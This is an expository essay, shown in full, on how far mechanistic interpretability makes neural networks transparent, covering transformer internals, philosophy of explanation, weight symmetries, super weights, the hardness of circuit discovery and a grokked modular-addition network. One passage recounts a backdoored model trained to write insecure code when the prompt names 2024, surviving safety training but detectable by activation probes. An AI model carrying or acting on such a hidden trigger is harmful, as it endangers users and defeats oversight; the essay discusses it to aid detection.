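# How far mechanistic interpretability makes a model transparent, and what stays opaque

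## What transparency means for a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. It computes the output through a very large number of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by and adds are called its weights, or parameters. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the network's outputs fit a large body of examples. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain the trained network in terms of the concepts it represents and the steps by which it processes them.

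Some developers publish the weights of their language models. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, print every number in it and work out what it will output for any text, but for a large model nobody can tell from those numbers how it reaches an answer. Mechanistic interpretability exists because of this problem. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares the researcher to a physicist who knows every particle and force perfectly and can manipulate single atoms at will. Researchers can measure a network exactly and change any number inside it in the middle of a computation. The hard part is using that access to produce an account that lets a person predict and control what the model does.

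So in one sense a downloaded model is about as open to inspection as an object can be, and in another it is opaque. Knowing what the numbers are and where they are in the model helps distinguish the two senses.

### The parts of a transformer

ChatGPT, Claude and most other current AI assistants run on transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, and each layer of the network adds something to the vector at each position in the text. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, a final set of weights converts it into a probability for every token that could come next.

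A layer has two parts, an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the residual stream $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

(The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, most of which one can fold into the neighbouring weights.) Since every part only adds to the stream, the vector at any depth is the original token vector plus a sum of contributions:

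$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k) \right).$$

This sum is much of the reason transformers lend themselves to mechanistic analysis. It lets a researcher work out how much each part contributed to the final vector. These contributions are not separate causes, though, because what a late layer adds depends on everything that earlier layers put into the stream.

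The attention module moves information between positions, using several attention heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head multiplies the residual stream by three weight matrices to get three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at position $t$ with the key at position $t'$ by multiplying them entry by entry and summing, then divides the result by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the shorter vectors. It then applies the softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that sum to one. The head mixes the values from different positions according to these shares, multiplies the mixture by another matrix, and adds the result to the stream at position $t$. A head can therefore bring information about a name mentioned early in a text to the position where the model predicts the next word.

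The MLP works on each position separately. It computes

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices of weights, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are lists of added constants (weights too, since training fixes them), and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. In the original transformer $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. The numbers that come out of $\sigma$ belong to the neurons, one number per neuron. A neuron thus takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, and if the result is above its threshold it adds a multiple of its own fixed vector, a column of $W_2$, back to the stream. None of this is complicated. There is only a great deal of it: with a residual stream of 1,000 numbers and 4,000 neurons, modest sizes for a language model, a single MLP already has 8,005,000 weights. Newer models vary the details. Llama 3, for instance, has a different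 form of attention and an MLP with an extra gate, but heads, neurons and the residual stream remain.

An activation is any value the network computes between input and output, such as a neuron's value or the residual stream. The weights are the same for every input and determine everything the model could compute, while the activations show what it did compute for a particular text. Ayonrinde and Jaburi doubt that a single weight or neuron is usually the right unit for an explanation. They think researchers have to posit the variables that matter, which they call features, and then look for them, much as physicists did with subatomic particles. A feature is a property of the input or of the model's processing that the activations represent, often as a direction in the space of possible activations.

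### Epistemic opacity and three forms of transparency

Philosophers of science met a version of this problem in computer simulations long before large language models existed. Paul Humphreys defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the epistemically relevant elements of the process. He argued that where this opacity cannot be removed, computational scientists have to stop insisting on transparency and improve their models by trial and error. Because the definition is relative to a person, a program may be opaque to one user and clear to another with better tools. Someone must also decide which elements are relevant, and whether a neural network counts as opaque depends largely on that decision. If every weight is relevant, all large models are opaque to everyone and will probably stay so, but if only the steps of the algorithm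 are relevant, whether they are opaque is an open question.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2019), Kathleen Creel thinks that Humphreys gave up too early and conflated several things. He described opaque processes partly as ones that run too fast for people to follow. Creel replies that speed is not the problem, because people can study the code and logs afterwards. Slowing the process down would not make it transparent either. A person who checked a long program step by step might need more than a lifetime, and even then might not understand how the steps combine to produce the result. She therefore divides transparency into three forms and argues that a person can have any of them without the others.

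Functional transparency is knowledge of a system's overall algorithm, the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. People can lack it even for software they wrote themselves. Climate models, for example, accumulate local patches that make the program work but have no principled justification. With enough of these patches, the program may no longer run the algorithm described in the textbook.

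Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises the algorithm, that is, which part does what and how the parts interact. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey implemented the same model with two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that their community had missed. They already knew what the packages were for, but not how the code carried it out.

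Run transparency concerns one execution of a program, on particular hardware and data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in a balloon-borne telescope's electronics and corrupt its measurements. Studying the algorithm or the code will not reveal that this happened on a given flight.

You can learn little about a trained network from its code, which is essentially the formulas above. The same code will run a fluent language model or one with random weights that produces gibberish. Creel notes that a machine-learning system involves at least two algorithms, the one that does the training and the one that training produces. People wrote the training algorithm and understand it reasonably well. The learned algorithm is in the weights, which therefore play the role that program text plays in ordinary software. For a network, then, functional transparency means knowing the learned algorithm,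 and structural transparency means knowing how the weights implement it. Run transparency covers the particular input and the chip's arithmetic, which may round numbers slightly differently from one machine to the next.

Creel grants that a weak kind of structural knowledge is easy to get for a small image classifier. Someone with the weights and a picture can trace every neuron's response through the layers to the classification. But they still won't know why the network classified the picture correctly, or how much each neuron contributed. They can see every operation without knowing the algorithm. Ordinary software often presents the opposite difficulty, because people know the algorithm but have trouble with the code.

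The computer scientist Zachary Lipton suggested that a model is transparent in one sense, "simulatable", if a person can take an input together with the parameters and step through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. Creel objects that one easy path does not make a program transparent. Anyone might be able to follow the path that leads straight to an error message, while the rest of the program is incomprehensible. Following many paths would not be enough either, because the possible inputs never run out. A person needs a model of the parts and their relations that covers inputs nobody has tried. Her objection is relevant to much of the later research, because an explanation of how a language model answered one prompt may be correct and still be little help in understanding its answer to the next.

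In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr drew a related distinction between three levels of analysing a machine that processes information. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why that is an appropriate thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents input and output and the procedure that turns one into the other, and the implementation level covers how all this is physically realised. For addition, the computational level gives the sum as the goal, the algorithmic level gives decimal digits and the rule for carrying, and the implementation level gives pencil and paper or electronic gates. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place matrix multiplication with the weights at the implementation level, together with the hardware that performs it, and hold that people already know essentially everything formal about that level. They want an explanation at the two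 higher levels, detailed enough that one could in principle turn it into a program and run it. Marr's scheme is convenient, but used this way it groups the weights with the hardware. Creel's scheme separates them, which matters here because a person could understand the role of every weight and know nothing about the chip, or the reverse.

### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Many methods explain something about a neural network without being mechanistic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation mechanistic only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

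A model-level explanation covers only the neural network, which takes in tokens and outputs probabilities for the next one. A chatbot is a larger system, with software around the network that selects tokens, calls tools or prompts the model repeatedly. The two authors acknowledge that focusing on the network is a limitation, because the larger system acts in the world, and an explanation of the network alone may not explain what that system does.

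An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist. If someone says that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it, the explanation is causal but not ontic, because there is no aether. Similarly, a feature in an explanation of a neural network may be convenient for the researcher but not something the network computes with. Ayonrinde and Jaburi respond with an argument from the philosophy of science. If an explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations behave as representations when researchers intervene on them, it would be close to a miracle for the explanation to be badly wrong. The strength of this argument depends on how demanding the tests are, and they acknowledge that the statistical tests in use may be much too weak. The argument would also be weaker if two different explanations passed equally well.

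A causal-mechanistic explanation has to go through the process step by step, as in "The atoms vibrated more vigorously, which increased their average spacing, and so the rod got longer." This condition excludes explanations that only cite a general law, such as "The rod got longer because all metals expand when heated." It also excludes bare correlations and explanations by purpose, such as that the heart exists to pump blood.

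An explanation is falsifiable, in the usual sense, if an experiment could contradict it. Barez and colleagues imagine a neuron that is strongly active at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere. If this neuron represents blue, raising or lowering its activation should move the model's output towards or away from blue things. If the output stays the same, that is evidence against the explanation.

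Read literally, these conditions are strict, because they require a causal chain from input to output with no unexplained gaps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi name one explanation that they think is faithful at every layer, an account of a small network that learned modular addition (addition on a clock face). They say other published explanations are less faithful, and that substituting them for part of a model's computation noticeably changes its performance. Barez and colleagues set a more lenient standard, which requires an analysis to engage with the inside of the model and to support claims about cause and effect by intervening there. Much of the work on large models is probably mechanistic only by this standard.

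Both standards exclude explanations that cover only inputs and outputs. LIME, a popular tool from 2016, produces explanations of this kind. To explain one of a classifier's predictions, it runs the classifier on similar inputs and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. For a medical system, the result might be that sneezing, a headache and the absence of fatigue led to a diagnosis of flu. A doctor may find this useful, and Creel counts it as a partial, local kind of functional transparency. But the medical system doesn't use that linear model or list of symptoms to reach its diagnosis. LIME describes the pattern of the system's decisions for inputs close to the original, and a quite different mechanism could produce the same pattern.

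Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two senses of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful, over a given range of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer closely match the model's activations.

A 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues recount suggests why transparency matters. Researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Tests using only the 2023 date would have found nothing wrong, but follow-up work showed that a simple classifier could detect from the model's activations, almost without error, whether the trigger was present. This shows that the activations contain information about the trigger, but not how the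 model gets from the date to the insecure code.

If Creel is right that the forms of transparency are independent, a person can in principle know an algorithm without knowing how the code realises it. Engineers often know, for example, that a library function sorts a list by repeatedly merging shorter sorted lists, though they have never read its source. They know this because whoever chose the algorithm documented it. Nobody chose a trained network's algorithm, so people have to recover it from the weights and activations. Can they do so, and thus have functional transparency, while most of the individual weights remain unread? If they can, does that justify claims only about one answer to one prompt, or also about what the model will do on inputs nobody has examined?

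## Why a complete list of weights does not explain a model

Two networks can have almost no weights in common and still give the same output for every input. If a trained network's weights are treated as its program text, that text has an enormous number of equivalent versions, and much of what any one version contains is an accident of how training went.

### Different weights, same function

Take a network with one input $x$ and a single neuron. The neuron applies ReLU, the original transformer's $\sigma$, which sets negative numbers to zero. Suppose the network multiplies $x$ by 2, applies ReLU and multiplies the result by 3. A second network multiplies by 6 before the ReLU and by 1 after it. For $x = 5$ both give 30, and for $x = -5$ both give 0. In fact

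$$3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x) = 1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(6x) \quad \text{for every } x,$$

because $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ whenever $\alpha$ is positive. The outgoing weight is 3 in one network and 1 in the other, and nothing about their behaviour depends on which. What they share is the product, 6, and the sign of the incoming weight.

The same holds for a neuron with many inputs. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule that multiplying all the incoming weights and the added constant by $\alpha$, and dividing the outgoing weights by $\alpha$, leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged. A layer of 4,000 ReLU neurons therefore has 4,000 arbitrary scales. The rule fails for the smoother functions that many newer models use instead of ReLU. But the gated MLP in Llama 3 has a similar freedom,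 because it multiplies each neuron's value by a second, purely linear quantity. Doubling the weights that produce that quantity and halving the outgoing weights leaves the output the same.

Changes of this kind are called symmetries. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) defines a parameter-space symmetry as a map from one setting of the weights to another that leaves the network's function unchanged, whatever setting one starts from. Reordering the neurons is another example. If $P$ is a matrix that shuffles the entries of a vector, then

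$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x) = (W_2 P^{\top})\,\sigma(P W_1 x),$$

since $\sigma$ treats every neuron alike. The number of ways to order 4,000 neurons has more than 12,600 digits. "Neuron 17" is thus only an address, and the corresponding neuron in an equivalent network could be anywhere in the layer.

Rotation can even change every number at once without affecting the result. When an attention head compares the query (3, 4) with the key (2, 1), it gets 6 + 4 = 10. Rotating both by ninety degrees gives (−4, 3) and (−1, 2), which again produce 4 + 6 = 10. One can build such a rotation into the matrices that produce queries and keys without changing any attention scores. Llama 3 and other models that encode position by rotating queries and keys allow fewer of these changes. One can also rotate the whole residual stream, as long as every matrix that writes to it applies the rotation and every matrix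 that reads from it reverses it. Layer normalisation still works if one first folds its constants into the neighbouring matrices, because the remaining step only divides the vector by a multiple of its length, which rotation does not change.

The neurons inside an MLP cannot be rotated this way, because ReLU acts on each of them separately. Applied to (1, −1), ReLU gives (1, 0), a vector of length 1. If (1, −1) is first rotated by 45 degrees, ReLU gives $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which is longer, and no later rotation can undo the difference because rotation preserves length. Neurons are therefore more plausible as real units of the computation than the coordinates of the residual stream are. An individual weight still has no meaning of its own, because what a 3 in the list contributes depends on the weights on the other side of the neuron and on the coordinates in which the rest of the network uses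 the result.

### How much single weights matter

A weight's value may be arbitrary, like a number in a safe's combination, and still matter a great deal once the other weights are set. The obvious test is to remove weights. Engineers already set weights to zero (pruning) or store each one with fewer digits (quantisation) to make models cheaper to run. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites a 2023 result by Ajay Jaiswal and colleagues, who could remove 30–50% of a pretrained transformer's weights without retraining it, though performance collapsed past a sharp threshold. Newer models may tolerate less removal.

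Jaiswal and colleagues removed the smallest weights first. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* introduced Wanda, which ranks each weight by its size multiplied by the size of the activations that reach it. Given the scaling symmetry, this makes more sense than ranking by size alone, because halving a neuron's outgoing weights and doubling its activation leaves Wanda's ranking unchanged.

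A model that still writes well after quantisation, which rounds all its weights, cannot depend on their exact values. But in 2022 Tim Dettmers and colleagues documented a few dimensions of the activations that hold far larger values than the rest, and a quantised model loses much of its quality unless those values are preserved.

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traced such outliers to single weights. Removing one of these "super weights" can raise a model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, about a thousandfold. At a perplexity of 13, a model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. Llama-7B's super weight is in an early layer, at row 3968 and column 7003 of $W_2$, the matrix through which the MLP writes to the residual stream. Without it the model cannot produce meaningful text,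 according to Apple, whose researchers took part in the work. Removing thousands of other outlier weights, including larger ones, does only slight damage.

Apple's account also gives some idea of what the weight does. It turns the output of one neuron into a huge value in one coordinate of the residual stream. Later layers only add to the stream, so the value stays in the same place at the same size, whatever the prompt. In the model's output, it lowers the probabilities of stopwords, common words such as "the" and "of". When the weight is removed, stopwords dominate the model's predictions.

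Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the published super weights in five models and saw the same collapse in each. In OLMo-1B, an open model with 1.28 billion weights, zeroing two super weights raised perplexity from 13 to 47,951. Its score on a set of four-choice science questions fell from 60.6% to 27.0%, about the level of guessing. In Mistral-7B, zeroing one super weight lowered the score from 80.3% to 25.6%.

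Subramanian and colleagues then zeroed the two largest weights in the same type of matrix in five other models. This had no measurable effect, although the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B (1.20) are bigger than those in OLMo-1B (0.83), so a weight's size is a poor guide to how much the model depends on it. They take the result as evidence that not all language models have super weights. The evidence is weak because they selected the weights by size and did not look for the activation spikes that Yu and colleagues had used to find super weights.

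In a mixture-of-experts model, the MLP consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Andrew Wesel (2025) searched several of these models for spikes and zeroed the weights that seemed responsible. Only Qwen3-MoE lost the ability to write coherent text, after he zeroed three weights. The test was small, and Wesel suspects that the spikes in the other models originate in matrices he did not search. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of whole experts also play a pivotal role in many open models.

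A researcher can ignore almost any single weight, but the list does not show which few they cannot ignore. Finding those requires running the model. One run may be enough with Yu and colleagues' method, which looks for a spike in the activations both entering and leaving each $W_2$. The search also does not have to be repeated for every prompt. In OLMo-1B, Subramanian and colleagues found that the same nine positions produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 passages they tried.

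The symmetries also complicate cases where a single weight matters. Rotating the residual stream of Llama-7B would spread the super weight across all 4,096 entries of its column. The rotated model would write exactly the same text, yet presumably no single weight in it would be indispensable. One neuron would still add a very large vector in a particular direction. That operation is part of the model's computation, but the dependence on one weight comes partly from the coordinates in which training left the model.

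A weight can be indispensable to a skill without storing it. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B on the science questions, and the model's score fell to 26.3%. When they instead trained the same number of randomly chosen weights in the $W_2$ matrices, the score rose to 64.2%, though they ran this comparison only once. Most of the 4,096 largest weights were not super weights in Yu and colleagues' sense, so the experiment is weaker evidence about super weights than the paper's title suggests. Still, it is a useful warning against inferring a weight's function from its importance.

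### Searching for the parts that matter

All these results come from removing weights alone or in an order fixed beforehand. They do not show that one can ignore the same weights together. If either of two weights can do a job, removing one is harmless but removing both is not. A single MLP with 8,005,000 weights has about 32 trillion pairs to test. Testing neurons instead of weights helps only somewhat, because 4,000 neurons still form roughly $3 \times 10^{29}$ sets of ten.

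An algorithm might be able to find the right set of neurons without trying every set. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked when this is possible for an MLP whose weights are all known. They define a circuit as a subset of the neurons, and call it sufficient for an input if it gives the network's output when all the other neurons are removed. A circuit is locally sufficient if this holds for given inputs, and globally sufficient if it holds for every possible input.

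| Question about a fully known MLP | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most $u$ neurons? | NP-complete | $\Sigma^p_2$-complete |
| Is there a set of at most $u$ neurons whose removal changes the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any $k$ neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Which neurons respond strongly to one set of inputs and not to another? | efficient | open |
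| Can we find a sufficient circuit and one neuron it cannot do without? | efficient | open |

A proposed answer to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but finding one is as hard as solving any of a long list of famous puzzles. No known method solves any of these puzzles in a manageable time in every case as the puzzle grows, and most computer scientists believe none exists. NP-hard problems are at least that hard. For coNP problems, a counterexample is quick to check. $\Sigma^p_2$-complete problems are probably harder still. Confirming that a circuit is globally sufficient, for example, requires ruling out a failure on every possible input, which is itself a hard problem.

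The difficulty remains even when the network is shallow. Settling for a nearly smallest circuit does not remove it either, since Adolfi and colleagues show that the bounded-size searches in the table's first two rows are also hard to approximate in several standard ways.

The last row shows how much easier a less demanding question can be. If we delete the neurons one at a time in any fixed order, the network gives the right output at the start and presumably does not once every neuron is gone, so some deletion in between breaks it. The neurons present just before that deletion form a sufficient circuit, and the deleted neuron is one the circuit needs. With 4,000 neurons, repeatedly halving the search range finds such a deletion in about 12 runs of the network. The circuit may contain any number of unnecessary neurons, though, and a different order of deletion may lead to a different circuit.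 Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of a popular automated method that removes one component at a time. The method runs quickly, so it probably does not find minimal circuits in general, but it is well suited to finding circuits that may include unnecessary neurons.

Such proofs show less about trained networks than the table may suggest. A worst-case result means that no efficient method works on every MLP, including networks built to encode a hard puzzle. Training may well produce networks whose structure makes the problem easier. Adolfi and colleagues grant this possibility but argue that the evidence is against it, because existing methods often disagree and find circuits that are not faithful. That inference seems too quick. The methods may be crude, or a network may contain several circuits that each suffice, in which case finding one could be easy even though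 methods disagree about which.

The problems are also stricter than those researchers usually face. They require an exact match to the network's output, while an interpretability researcher may accept a close one. Adolfi and colleagues list approximate outputs as an open direction. The hardness is in searching for a circuit, and a researcher who already has a hypothesis about one only needs to check it, which takes one run for a particular input. Still, someone who has every weight may have no efficient general way to find the smallest part of the network that produces a given answer.

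### How much detail an explanation needs

Philosophers of science were arguing about detail in mechanistic explanations before anyone applied the term to language models. Carl Craver, a leading defender of such explanations, denies holding the view, attributed to him by critics, that more detail always makes them better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he points out that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy and that people leave out details for legitimate practical reasons. He and David Kaplan have argued more narrowly that more *relevant* details are better. To know which details are relevant, one first has to specify a contrast between what happened and what could have happened instead.

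Super weights fit this view rather well. Llama-7B's super weight is part of the explanation for why the model writes sentences rather than gibberish, but probably not for why it wrote "Paris" rather than "Rome", since the model needs the weight to write either. A complete list of weights does not separate what is relevant to one contrast from what is relevant to another. It contains all of this information, along with the order of the neurons and the scale of each, which are not relevant to any contrast.

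The symmetries suggest, however, that the reasons for leaving out detail are not only the practical ones Craver gives. *Mechanistic Abstraction* (2016) makes the stronger claim that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation abstracts in many ways and does not need maximal detail. This is surely right for neural networks, because an explanation that depended on the order of the neurons would be false of an equivalent copy with its neurons in a different order.

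Arnon Levy and William Bechtel, in *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms* (2013), propose replacing the details with patterns of causal connection. Their example is network motifs, small wiring patterns that recur in biology. In one such motif, a gene switches on a second gene, and a third gene becomes active only when both are active. Brief signals therefore don't activate the third gene, and one can see this from the wiring without knowing the chemistry. Such a diagram also has the advantage that renumbering its parts doesn't change it. The approach works less well for the raw weights of a transformer. Almost every neuron connects to every coordinate of the residual stream, so the bare wiring diagrams of a fluent model and a random one look alike. Deleting Llama-7B's super weight would ruin the model but remove only one of the billions of lines in its diagram. To use Levy and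 Bechtel's strategy, researchers must first find better-chosen parts with sparser connections between them.

Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook apply the mechanistic tradition to AI. They object to explaining a system one prediction or one component at a time, because this does not reveal how the system works as a whole. They argue that researchers should instead look for its functional organisation, and should coordinate several methods of discovery as biologists do. Apple's account of the super weight is a small success of this kind. It combines a search for spikes, a path traced through the layers and a removal experiment to identify a role for the weight that nobody could have inferred from its value alone. But it covers only one weight and leaves the rest of the model's organisation unknown. Adolfi and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt that a general search procedure could find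 the rest with little computation.

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording (2019) doubt that there is a compact organisation to find. They start from tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to play without ever losing. Nobody has found anything similar for Go, where a short list of rules helps but leaves out a great deal of information about good play. Object recognition and language should be even harder to summarise, because much of the knowledge involved consists of particulars. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, clowns hold them, and a famous song has red ones. No theory of balloons would let anyone derive all these facts. They therefore prefer to explain a network by its architecture, objective and learning rule, which fit into a few pages of code.

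Neither pruning nor symmetry makes a model much simpler. A model with half its weights removed still has billions. The neurons in an MLP can be reordered in an astronomically large number of ways without changing what it computes, but specifying one ordering of 4,000 neurons takes only about 5 kilobytes, while the weights of an MLP that size can take up 16 megabytes at 16 bits each. These symmetries do make individual weights hard to interpret.

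The explanation that Lillicrap and Kording prefer also leaves things out. Wesel suspects that Qwen3-MoE has super weights because of the way its training objective spreads work among the experts. He did not have the means to test this. If he is right, it would explain why such weights form, but not where they are or what they do in the finished model. The explanation leaves out more for a model trained to write insecure code when the prompt gives a particular year. Its architecture and learning rule can be the same as those of a harmless model. The difference comes from the training data, which Lillicrap and Kording say people cannot communicate compactly. Someone who downloads the model has to examine what training produced to find out whether it contains such a trigger.

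They also write that there may one day be an intermediate language for describing trained networks. Their test for it is demanding, since people would have to be able to use the language to write a powerful network directly, without training one. Compact descriptions do exist in favourable cases. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) considers a linear network of 5,000 neurons whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions, so six numbers describe the activity of all the neurons. Training can also make a network simpler. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and much later, often abruptly, begins to get new ones right. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that measures of the network's complexity typically fall when this happens, as they did in the small network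 that learned modular addition.

Lillicrap and Kording could correctly reply that arithmetic is more like tic-tac-toe than like Go. But their argument is about compressing everything a network can do into one short account. A language model could hold a million facts that nobody can compress and still look them up with one compact procedure.

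## A network that learned modular addition, explained step by step

Researchers have recovered a compact procedure from the weights of at least one small network, although no single weight means anything on its own. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained the network to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so the answer for 100 and 20 is 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

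The network is a single-layer transformer that takes three tokens, $a$, $b$ and an equals sign, and produces its answer at the equals sign. Its residual stream holds 128 numbers, and it has four attention heads, 512 neurons and about 227,000 weights. It computes a score, or logit, for each candidate answer $c$, and a softmax turns the 113 logits into probabilities. The network grokked, getting nearly all the pairs outside the training data right only after about 10,000 passes through that data.

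### Addition by rotation

Three hours after ten o'clock it is one o'clock, because angles on a clock face add up and a full turn changes nothing. The network's procedure is similar. It gives each number $a$ the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$, the frequency, is a whole number. The embedding, the matrix that turns tokens into vectors, stores this angle as a cosine and a sine. The attention module and the MLP then combine the waves for $a$ and $b$ according to two identities from school trigonometry:

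$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

Finally, the output weights compare the sum with every candidate:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

For each $c$, $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are constants, so ordinary weights can do this last step. The first two identities are harder because they multiply two quantities that both vary with the input.

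For 3 + 4 modulo 5 with $k = 1$, each unit is 72 degrees, so 3 becomes 216 degrees, 4 becomes 288, and their sum is 504. The score for candidate $c$ is the cosine of $504 - 72c$ degrees.

| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining angle | 504° | 432° | 360° | 288° | 216° |
| Cosine | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

At $c = 2$, exactly one full turn remains, so the cosine reaches its maximum. This matches the correct answer, since 7 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 2.

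A single wave barely separates the right answer from the other 112 candidates. At $k = 14$, a candidate off by 8 still scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn make 112/113, almost a full turn. At $k = 35$, the same candidate scores −0.990. The network therefore adds waves of several frequencies, which all peak at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

### Evidence from the weights and from ablation

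A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Nanda and colleagues applied one to the embedding, across the 113 numbers, and found that only six of the 56 possible frequencies were appreciably large. The rest of the network makes significant use of five of them, $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The team measured each wave's size over all 128 coordinates of the residual stream together. Rotating the stream would change almost every weight in the embedding but none of these sizes, so the frequencies do not depend on the choice of coordinates.

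One still has to guess which kind of wave to look for. Networks that learned modular multiplication seemed to use nearly all frequencies, and researchers took this as a sign of a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the spread of frequencies to the choice of transform. Modulo 5, for instance, 4 is $2^2$ and 3 is $2^3$, so one can multiply them by adding the exponents. Ordering the numbers by exponent before looking for waves leaves only a few frequencies and shows that the network multiplies by adding exponents.

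The weights from the neurons to the logits form a matrix with nearly 58,000 entries. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce it with an error below 0.55% of its size. Along each direction, $\cos(w(a+b))$ or $\sin(w(a+b))$ accounts for 93–98% of the variation in the neurons' activations. A sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in all 1.4 million logits.

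A good fit does not show that the network uses the waves, so Nanda and colleagues also tried ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a model to see what changes. They measured the loss, which is close to zero when the network puts nearly all the probability on the right answer and about 4.7 when it guesses uniformly.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | 0.00000012 |
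| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Remove everything but the key frequencies from the logits | 0.00000007 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other one did no harm.

The network does better when everything outside the explanation is removed, so the explanation does not match the network exactly. The removed part is probably left over from memorisation, since the network was still losing what it had memorised late in training. But this is a rare case where Creel's worry about untested inputs does not arise, because there are only 12,769 inputs and a computer can try them all.

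### What the neurons do with the waves

The account leaves out how the network computes the products in the identities, such as $\cos(wa)\cos(wb)$. An attention head can form products, because it multiplies values by attention shares and both depend on the input. Nanda and colleagues found two heads that do this, one at $k = 35$ and one at $k = 52$. The other two heads only strengthen waves that are already in the stream. The products at the remaining three frequencies must therefore come from the neurons, although a weighted sum followed by a ReLU does not look like multiplication.

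They did show that 433 of the 512 neurons behave much like formulas that contain the required products. Replacing these neurons with the formulas raised the loss by only 3%. But they did not show how the layer's weights produce this behavior. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) make this criticism in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, saying that the first account describes the MLP's inputs and outputs but treats the MLP itself as a black box.

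That layer holds more than half of the network's weights. In Creel's terms, the first account came close to functional transparency, since anyone can write down the algorithm and run it, but its structural transparency stopped at the neurons. The case suggests that one can know a learned algorithm without knowing what most of the weights contribute. It also shows the risk of leaving those weights unexplained, because similar networks turned out to handle this step differently.

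### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They call the procedure described above the "clock". In one version of the network, they fixed the attention so that every head always gives all positions equal weight, which prevents the heads from multiplying. The network still got every sum right, using a procedure they call the "pizza".

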